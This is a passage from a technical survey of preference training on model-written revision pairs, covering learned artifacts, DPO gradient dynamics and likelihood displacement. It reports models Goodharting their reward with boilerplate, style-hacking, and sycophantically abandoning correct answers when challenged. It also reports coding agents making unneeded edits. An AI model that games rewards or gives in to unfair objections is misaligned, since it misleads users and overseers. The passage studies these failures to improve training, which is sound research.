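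The example uses invented percentages, puts both features on the same scale, and captures how well an answer follows the principle in a single number. It also assumes an extreme case, in which the marker appears in every revision and no draft. If only half of the revisions had the marker, and those were no better or worse than the rest, its first gradient would be 0.25, less than the principle's. Its weight would still have no limit, because no pair would count against it.

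A real language model also has no ready-made feature for "follows the principle". It has to work this out from the meaning of the whole answer, while it can recognise a stock phrase from a few words. A real model therefore probably learns the principle less well than the example suggests.

More revision pairs of the same kind would not stop the model from learning the marker. Moya and colleagues prove, for small weights, that a model's reliance on such features comes from the average differences in the training distribution, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights.

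### Repeated emojis and endless farewells

Zhang's replication with Llama 3-8B is the clearest example of an artifact passing from revisions into a trained model. Zhang first trained the base model to follow instructions, using the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. The model then drafted, criticised and revised answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's preference data, producing about 11,000 conversations. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the final revisions, then trained it with DPO on about 5,000 of the pairs that GPT-4o had judged.

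The final model was safer than the instruction-tuned model. On HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. But the average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. It dropped by one point in the second turn of the conversations and by about 0.2 in the first.

The final model also failed to end some of its answers. In one, it thanked the user, wished them a great day with a smiley, invited further questions, and then kept repeating much the same thing. Zhang traced this to the fine-tuning data, in which many final revisions contained repeated emojis. On this account, the small model learned to end answers with repetition and applied the pattern to whole sentences. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspecting the data. Zhang left cleaning the revisions and retraining to later work.

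Zhang attributes the lower MT-Bench score to the model declining some toxic questions. The loops might also explain part of it, especially in the second turn, when the first answer is still in the context.

The experiment shows that revisions contain artifacts and that a model can learn them. It doesn't show the effect of the automatic label, because GPT-4o judged the preference pairs and the model had already learned the emojis by imitation. The second stage was also unlikely to remove them. The fine-tuned model wrote both answers in each pair, so both could end the same way, and a feature that both answers share has a difference of zero and gets no gradient. If Zhang had paired emoji-filled revisions with clean drafts and always labelled the revision as chosen, the emojis would have had the same role as the marker in the worked example.

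Zhang also concludes that larger models don't have this problem, on the grounds that the original 52-billion-parameter model didn't. That may be true of the loops, since a larger model probably writes cleaner revisions and may be less likely to turn repeated emojis into repeated sentences. But Bai and colleagues saw stock phrases in their large models when they trained them too long in the reinforcement learning stage. The models became overly harsh towards harmful prompts or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea firmly and at length, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

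Those models had trained against a preference model built from judged pairs, so neither the automatic label nor revision pairs produced the boilerplate directly. Bai and colleagues describe it as Goodharting, in which a model raises a score until the score no longer measures what it was meant to. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers seemed to help. The boilerplate shows that a model of that size can still overlearn a style, and its fluent, kindly sentences are much harder to notice in a dataset than a row of emojis.

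### When one source always wins

Few experiments measure artifacts in revision pairs directly, but several study preference data in which one source always supplies the chosen answer. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such data affects safety. They built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts and used them to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Only answers rated 5 counted as successful attacks.

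In one version, GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model in training wrote every rejected one. In another, the model in training wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. A third version also used a reward model, but with answers from 11 different models. The table gives the attack success rates, with results for the original human-labelled pairs in the last column.

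| Model | GPT-4o always chosen | Own answers, judged | 11 models, judged | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16% | 30% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 3% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 27% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 29% | 39% | 41% |

The models had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, which satisfied the training objective without making them much safer. When GPT-4o's answers were always the chosen ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there. With judged answers from a single model, it declined gradually. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the others almost perfectly.

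Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to mixing answers from different models, but their results suggest that the labels matter too. Training on judged pairs from 11 models gave attack success rates 41% to 90% lower than training on pairs in which GPT-4o always won, even though the judged pairs also mixed answers from different models. The two datasets contain different texts, so this isn't a clean comparison of labels, but it fits the worked example, because no single author's style always wins in a judged pool.

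Revision pairs fall between these cases. A single model writes both answers, as in the safest version, but the label depends on origin, as in the least safe one. The outcome probably depends on how easily a classifier can separate revisions from drafts. Across their datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success at a moderate level of separability. Pairs that were too easy to tell apart seemed to teach style, and pairs that were too similar seemed to carry little or no safety signal.

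The researchers also tried to find and remove the features that distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones, using pairs in which human-preferred answers from the original dataset were chosen over the model's own. Training on these pairs gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers brought it to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. None of these obvious features was responsible. Deleting every "here is a revised response" from a dataset therefore does not guarantee that the remaining differences are about the principle.

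Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied an even closer analogue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a developer can skip judging answers by having a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer every prompt and always choosing the larger model's answer.

They prove a simple formula for how well one feature predicts such labels. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, guessing from that feature alone is correct with probability

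$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

This is one half plus the first gradient in the worked example, which gives 100% for the marker and 86% for the principle. The proof assumes the two answers are independent, but the formula depends only on the average rates, so it also holds for revision pairs, where each revision depends on its draft.

Curci and colleagues caution that averages can hide shortcuts. If revision adds warnings to medical answers and removes them from cooking answers, warnings may be equally common in original and revised answers overall, but still predict the label within each subject. A model can tell the two subjects apart, so it can learn to favor warnings in medical answers and avoid them in cooking answers.

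One set of experiments tested whether a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, could distinguish chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems. For one pair of models, it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time, although the two models' answers were about equally long. For another pair, it did so 100% of the time.

Models trained on pairs in which the larger model's answer was always preferred reached much higher accuracy on the preference labels during training than models trained on judged data from many sources, but they improved less on other tests. For OLMo2-1B, the judged data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the pairs favouring the larger model lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In a further test, drawing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of the four models,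 though the gains were much smaller than those from judged data. Self-revision has only one reviser, so its data lacks the variety of answers drawn from nine models.

Wang and colleagues saw almost no effect on general ability, which seems to contradict Curci and colleagues, but the two groups used different tests. Wang and colleagues mostly asked multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, and the scores barely changed whichever preference data they used. Curci and colleagues also tested instruction following, mathematics and programming, where the way a model writes its answer matters more.

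### How much judging helps

Labels assigned by judges can also depend heavily on style. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined EmoPrefer, a dataset of human preferences between descriptions of emotions, and found almost no signal after removing the effects of style. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a small Gemma model on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preferences, by adjusting interpretable features inside the network. Training lowered the loss mainly by strengthening features related to presentation rather than features related to concepts such as honesty. The paper calls this "style-hacking". Suppressing the style features only partly solved the problem.

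Dropping ties was not enough in the worked example, because the marker gained weight even with a perfect judge. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found the same problem in real data. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents it had trained on, so they marked a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Standard DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

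Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels of pairs that differ only in style and gave them just enough weight to cancel the style signal in the remaining pairs at the start of training. Dropping the style-only pairs would have left that signal untouched. Reversing them improved accuracy, but the method needs a judge to identify those pairs.

Another option is to keep ties and label them by coin toss, which Moya and colleagues call tie training. In the worked example, the marker would then be in the rejected answer in half the ties, and its weight would shrink towards zero as the principle's weight grew.

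A controlled experiment with emojis shows that a marker can mislead a model even when every training label is correct about safety and some training pairs differ only in that marker. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) took pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, always marked the safe one as chosen, and gave it more copies of an emoji in most pairs. They also added ties, which paired safe answers with copies of themselves without the emojis. They then tested Llama-3.2-1B on pairs in which the unsafe answer usually had more emojis. With 500 randomly selected ties in the training data, the model preferred the safe answer only 59.3% of the time. Using the 500 ties on which the model had the strongest preference for one version raised this to 68.4%.

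### Differences that no single pair reveals

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference data can pass on a habit that none of its examples display. The habit was switching from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected to the model's answer to a factual question. OLMo-3-7B did this in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after DPO.

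In half of the DPO data, most pairs had a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, but the data contain almost no conversations where it could do so. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and in the 11 where a user corrects a fact, neither answer gives in. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs labelled by which model wrote each answer, the rate of giving in rose to 35%, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

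Training on only the judged part of the data produced less than half of the full increase, and so did imitating the chosen answers without the rejected ones. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

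Blank and colleagues chose this ratio because it approximates the reward that best fits labels based on an answer's origin. For revision pairs, the corresponding reward is $\log\,(v(y)/d(y))$. Such a reward also picks up tendencies too faint for a reader to notice.

In self-revision, the critique could create a difference in style between drafts and revisions. The model writes each revision to comply with a criticism of its draft, whether or not the criticism is fair. If the revisions show signs of that compliance, training a model to prefer them to the drafts could make it quicker to back down when a user objects. No experiment appears to have tested this, though one would need only existing pairs of drafts and revisions and a set of factual questions with a user who disagrees with the model's answers.

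## Revisions that change nothing, too much or the wrong thing

A *degenerate edit* is a revision that changes nothing relevant, destroys the answer or makes it worse. Unlike a revision with artifacts, which can still be better than its draft, a degenerate edit is never an improvement, but it is automatically labelled as preferred.

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, and the principle is "remove dangerous advice". The draft reads: "Yes, most healthy adults can take both at the usual doses. Don't take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours." This advice is sound and needs no revision. The table lists six revisions a model might write, none of which makes a useful preference pair.

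| Kind of edit | Revision |
|---|---|
| No change | The same text as the draft |
| Cosmetic rewording | "Yes, the majority of healthy adults can take both at the standard doses. Avoid taking more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours." |
| Deletion of useful content | "Yes, most healthy adults can take both." |
| Replacement by a generic statement | "Everyone's health is different, so it is important to make informed choices about medicines." |
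| Critique instead of a revision | "The response gives medical advice without knowing the user's history, which could be dangerous." |
| Correct answer changed to a wrong one | "No, you should never take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day." |

If a revision leaves the answer unchanged, the pair has no effect on the model, because the chosen and rejected texts are identical and their terms in the loss cancel. In this example, that only wastes some computation. If the draft had recommended 40 grams, the developer would also have lost a chance to teach the model the principle.

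Training on the reworded answer teaches the model to prefer "the majority of" to "most". This matters only if the reviser rewords many answers in the same way.

When a revision deletes the dose limit, the label trains the model to prefer an answer without the sentence most likely to prevent harm. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations of revision also report whether the revised answer kept the supported content of the original.

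The generic statement would fit almost any medical question, so a model can learn to give it far beyond this prompt. The same is true of an unneeded refusal. The wrong answer is worse, because the label trains the model to favour a false statement over a true one.

A judge who compared the texts could call the first two pairs ties and prefer the draft in the other four.

### Critiques in place of revisions

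Bai and colleagues needed worked examples to stop their model from confusing critiques with revisions. This is an easy mistake because, by the time the model has to revise, its context holds a question, an answer, a request for criticism, the criticism and another request. The model has to infer that its next text should address the user instead of discussing the answer. Because the worked examples all had the same format, they showed the model which kind of text follows each request.

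A stray critique can also cause errors in later rounds, because the cycle treats each revision as the next draft and the model may criticise and rewrite its own criticism. If the developer then builds preference pairs, the critique is automatically labelled as preferred, and the trained model learns to answer users with remarks about "the response". A filter for harmful content would probably miss the error, because a critique of a harmful answer is usually harmless.

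### Why a request to revise produces a change

The critique and revision requests in Constitutional AI don't give the model the option of leaving a good answer unchanged. A model trained to follow instructions will therefore tend to find a fault and change something. Bai and colleagues report that even their largest model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms.

Even a mild challenge can make a model's answers less accurate. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answered a classification question and a simulated user then challenged the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The model could confirm its answer or change it. Across ten models of the time, seven tasks and five challenges, models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. Models were more likely to change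 a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell because more of their initial answers were right.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Laban and colleagues suggest that users in the training data mostly challenge wrong answers, so models learn to change their answer when challenged. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on synthetic conversations in which changing the answer was right half the time. The best version cut the average loss of accuracy from 9.5 points to 3.8, which gives the explanation some support. They also warn that a model that never changed its answer would lose no accuracy in this test but would never correct a mistake.

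Newer models vary widely in how they respond to challenges. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models released in 2025 the same 200 reasoning and maths questions and challenged every answer in two separate ways. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
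| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers and corrected 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to that question but gave up 93 correct answers when told it was wrong. So a developer who tests a reviser with one wording can't expect it to behave the same way with another. Telling the model it is wrong is closer to a constitutional critique request, since both assume the answer has a fault.

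In self-revision, the objection also comes with reasons that the model wrote itself. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by having seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option. The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and the least stable, Llama-3.1-8B, abandoned 97.3%.

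The rate rose for every model, by 7.1 points on average, when the model was told that it had written the argument. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%. These arguments are probably more misleading than an ordinary critique, because the models wrote them to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes. But the result suggests that a mistaken critique is especially persuasive when it is presented as the model's own.

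### Revising as answering again

A model may also change an answer simply because it is generating a new one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' performance when revising their first answers and when answering the same questions afresh. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, four models did no better or worse when revising, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. When the task was to estimate the star rating that went with a film review, all five models made larger errors when revising. Revising gave a significant gain only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

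Human crowdworkers followed the same procedure and improved on all three tasks. They revised less often than the models, and more of their changes were improvements. Newer models did not match the crowdworkers. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the maths questions fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revision.

The models had been told to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When Tao and colleagues instead told them to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and their accuracy fell less, though it still fell.

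An explicit option to do nothing can help coding agents, which are models that edit software on their own, a great deal. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports for bugs that someone had already fixed, and the agents made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. With only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 60.5% of the time. An instruction to edit the code lowered this rate to 36.5%, and an instruction to reproduce the bug before fixing it lowered it to 47.5%. When the instruction added that, if the bug was missing, the agent should report this and make no changes, the rate rose to 88.5%.

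Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes edited code even when it recognised that the bug was already fixed. It recognised this in about 80% of cases with either of the last two instructions, but it made no edits in 65.5% of cases without the explicit option and 80.5% with it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) similarly reports that agents went on editing in 62% of the runs in which their own tests had all passed.

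Giving a model the option to do nothing can make it miss necessary changes. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini code with a faulty or incomplete fix, it wrongly made no changes in 77.3% of cases when it had only the bug report and in 93.6% when it also had the option to do nothing. A constitutional reviser allowed to leave drafts unchanged might likewise miss more real violations.

### How often revising overturns a correct answer

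In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) counted both kinds of change across 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The last column below, calculated from these counts, gives the share of automatic labels that would be wrong among pairs with exactly one correct answer.

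| Model and task | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 25% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 96 | 40 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 57% |

In most of the remaining pairs, both answers were right. The label would still mark the second as better.

Llama-3.1-70B would produce the worst labels even though it is the more careful reviser of the two Llama models. Each repaired 35% of its wrong answers, but the larger model overturned only 5.4% of its correct ones, compared with 19.1% for the smaller. The difference lies in the drafts. If $a$ is the share of drafts that are correct, $R$ the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs and $H$ the share of correct drafts that it overturns, the change in accuracy is

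$$(1-a)R - aH.$$

Revision raises accuracy only if $a$, the share of drafts that are already correct, is below $R/(R+H)$. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, this threshold is about 87%, but 89% of drafts were already correct, so revision did not help. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the threshold is about 65% and only 17% of drafts were correct, so even a careless reviser raised accuracy substantially.

The same arithmetic helps explain why revision worked well in the original Constitutional AI work, where most drafts had something to fix. A modern model that is already cautious produces far more good drafts, which revision can make worse.

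Tianzhu Zhang also had 11 models revise the same BoolQ drafts under five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to change the answer added more errors than corrections.

A higher average score can hide this kind of damage. In *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code to reproduce a chart, saw the result and revised the code. Revision raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score by 1.5%, mostly because more of the programs ran. Among charts whose code ran both before and after revision, the score fell by about 1%.

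### Models that learn to leave their answers alone

Training can also produce a model that hardly edits at all. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer a maths problem and then give a better second answer when told there might be an error. This goal differs from that of training on revision pairs, where the model sees only the user's question and learns to give a revision-like answer straight away.

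They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on correction traces, which are records of a wrong first attempt followed by a correct one. One method, STaR, kept only the model's own successful corrections. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong and correct answers that the model had written separately. The table gives the results on a set of competition maths problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

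| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with added pairs of correct answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In STaR's training data, the second attempt was always better than the first, as the automatic label assumes. After training on this data, the model changed more correct answers to wrong ones than before. Pair-SFT mostly taught the model to make fewer of these changes. Examples in which both attempts were correct were added to teach the model when to leave an answer alone, but after Pair-SFT on the expanded data, no second attempt changed a wrong answer to a correct one or the reverse.

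Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models changed their answers by dividing the edit distance between the first and second attempts by the combined length of both. The original model sometimes made large changes, but the fine-tuned models made small ones and often none.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt led to the same collapse. A model can earn a high reward on the training problems by learning to correct mistakes, or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. The reward does not favour correcting mistakes, and repeating the answer is easier to learn.

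The researchers' solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, they reward only the second attempt and penalise the model for changing how it writes the first, so it can't succeed just by improving its first answer. In the second, they reward both attempts and add a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets no bonus for repeating an answer and a penalty for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The trained model gained 4.4 points between attempts. Without the first stage it gained 2.2, and without the bonus 2.6.

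Later work has kept the basic idea but found limits. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that the penalty on the first attempt can make training collapse in small models, with the reward falling to zero. Tang and colleagues found that their chart-drawing model, after fine-tuning on single answers, repeated its first attempt in more than 80% of second attempts. They retrained it on revisions that had measurably improved the chart, then used reinforcement learning on alternative revisions of the same first attempt. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) still uses SCoRe as a baseline for newer methods.

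The risk with revision pairs is choosing a poor reviser. A model that has learned to repeat its first answer will produce many pairs that are useless for training, even if it answers questions well.

### Measuring the size of an edit

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Token overlap*, with words as the tokens, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one.

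One example draft is "Adults can take up to 8 grams of paracetamol a day. Take it with water." The dose is twice the usual limit. The draft has 15 words, 14 of them distinct, ignoring capitalization. The table compares four revisions of this draft, using whole words for both measures and dividing edit distance by the combined length of the two texts, as Kumar and colleagues did.

| Change | Edit distance | Divided by combined length | Token overlap | Effect |
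|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" becomes "4" | 1 | 0.03 | 87% | Removes a dangerous dose |
| "a day" becomes "per day" | 1 | 0.03 | 87% | None |
| "water" becomes "whisky" | 1 | 0.03 | 87% | Adds a second danger |
| The two sentences swap places | 8 | 0.27 | 100% | Almost none |

The first three revisions have identical scores, although one fixes the answer, one makes no real difference and one makes it worse. Swapping the sentences gives the largest edit distance but also the highest overlap, so one measure indicates a large change and the other a small one. Both measures count words without regard to meaning, so changing the single digit that matters most in this answer counts the same as changing any other word.

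A developer can still use these measures to find extreme cases. An edit distance of zero means the draft is unchanged, and a very low overlap suggests that the reviser replaced the whole answer. But discarding every pair with a small edit would remove the corrected dose along with the empty rewording. Edit distance was enough for Kumar and colleagues because they used it only to see how much their models were editing, and they checked each answer separately against a known solution.

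## How the training objective treats small and large edits

The effect of an edit depends on its size, its position in the answer, and the loss function. Under DPO, changing the first word of an answer can alter the training signal for every word after it. Training can even make the revised answer less likely than it was before training.

### The DPO gradient on a revision pair

As before, let $m = \beta\log\rho(y_1) - \beta\log\rho(y_0)$ be the lead of the revision $y_1$ over the draft $y_0$. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and a step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

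$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets pushes the revision's probability up, and the second pushes the draft's probability down. Both have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, use this sum to follow the gradient token by token. Up to the first difference, the draft and the revision have the same tokens in the same contexts, so their terms cancel exactly. If a revision changes only the last word of a 200-word answer, the first 199 words have no effect on training.

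A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. At the first changed token, both answers have the same context, so the gradient raises the new token's score and lowers the old token's score by the same amount.

Later words don't fully cancel, even if they are identical, because they follow different text. Suppose a user asks whether adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, and the revision changes only the opening:

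- Draft: "Sure, adults can take both."
- Revision: "Yes, adults can take both."

Training makes "adults" more likely after "Yes" and less likely after "Sure". The push on a token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, so a token that the model already expects gets only a small push. If the same parameters set the score in both contexts, the net push on a shared word is

$$(1-p_{\text{revision}})-(1-p_{\text{draft}})=p_{\text{draft}}-p_{\text{revision}}.$$

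The table shows this with invented probabilities, leaving out the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

| Shared token | Probability in draft | Probability in revision | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "," | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| "adults" | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| "can" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "take" | 0.95 | 0.92 | +0.03 |
| "both" | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

The score of the word "adults" falls, even though the word is correct and appears in the chosen answer. In a real network, the two contexts share only some of their parameters, so the model can partly learn to treat the two openings differently.

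Fodeh and colleagues call this problem gradient dilution. When only a few tokens determine which answer is better, much of the update can go to tokens that don't matter. Exact cancellation is also a drawback when the model gives a low probability to a correct word before the first difference, because DPO does nothing to raise it.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a DPO variant for reasoning paths that branch from a common beginning, which masks the shared opening tokens out of the loss. Those terms already cancel in the standard loss, so the mask alone should leave the gradient unchanged. Among the words the paths share, only those after the branch can cause problems.

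### How a chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, measured in log-probability relative to the reference model. This lead can grow even while both answers lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

The gradient shows when it happens. Let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the revision and the draft. A small step in the direction $g_1-g_0$ changes the revision's log-probability in proportion to

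$$g_1\cdot(g_1-g_0)=\|g_1\|^2-g_1\cdot g_0.$$

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes two opposing terms of this kind that govern the chosen answer's likelihood. Here, $\|g_1\|^2$ comes from raising the revision's probability, and $g_1\cdot g_0$ is the side effect of lowering the draft's. The revision loses probability whenever the side effect is larger.

For example, suppose that each gradient has two components, one for what the answers share and one for what distinguishes them. Let the revision's gradient be $g_1=(3,1)$ and the draft's be $g_0=(4,-1)$. The step is $g_1-g_0=(-1,2)$. It changes the revision's log-probability by $-3+2=-1$ and the draft's by $-4-2=-6$. The revision's lead over the draft grows by 5 and the loss falls, although the revision is now less likely. If both shared components were 3, the revision would gain 2 and the draft would lose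 2. The draft's shared component may be larger if the draft is longer, or if the model assigns lower probability to the shared words in the draft.

When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues tested which answers gain it in a simple setting, where a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred word and then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

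| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In the "Yes" over "No" case, the displacement was harmless because the probability moved to versions of "Yes" with different spacing or capitals. In the other cases, much of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning.

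A simplified model shows how training to prefer "No" over "Never" can lead to the answer "Yes". Each word has a number for how strongly it denies, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". A word's score depends on this number multiplied by the model's internal state. The training moves the state by $1-2=-1$, away from denial, which favours "Yes" most. The next table shows the effect of two large steps in that direction, starting from invented probabilities and with $\beta=0.1$.

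| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| After one step | 51% | 2% | 47% | 0.64 |
| After two steps | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 0.60 |

Real models represent each word with a long vector instead of a single number, but Razin and colleagues' analysis of them has the same form. The words that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Revising "never do this" to "I wouldn't do this" could likewise make "go ahead" more likely.

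*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives a related result for a model that ignores word order. DPO moves such a model's probability towards texts made up only of the words whose counts increase most from the rejected answer to the chosen one. If a revision added "please" three times and every other new word once, the extreme result would be "please please please". A real model takes account of word order, so this is a limiting case, but it suggests another way training could exaggerate patterns in a revision.

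Displacement is especially harmful when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier reports that DPO lowers performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct.

### Whether small edits are to blame

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement, a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood. This would be a problem for revision pairs, since a careful revision keeps most of its draft. In *GAW-PO* (2026), Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues still describe this fall as most likely when the two answers differ in only a few tokens.

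Razin and colleagues tested whether edit distance predicts displacement. They ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback preference data by edit distance relative to length, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. It didn't predict displacement, and the chosen answers became more likely in nearly all the groups.

A measure based on the model's internal representations worked much better. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the vectors that the model computes while reading answer $y$ (its *hidden embeddings*). The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

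$$H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2.$$

The CHES score uses the same two opposing terms as before, but with their signs reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the CHES ranking perfectly matched the severity of displacement for the models shown.

The score also depends on length. If a revision halves its draft and the embeddings are otherwise similar, $H(y_l)$ is about twice $H(y_w)$, which gives a high positive score. Razin and colleagues likewise found that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. Revisions that mostly delete text may therefore be riskier than revisions that add text.

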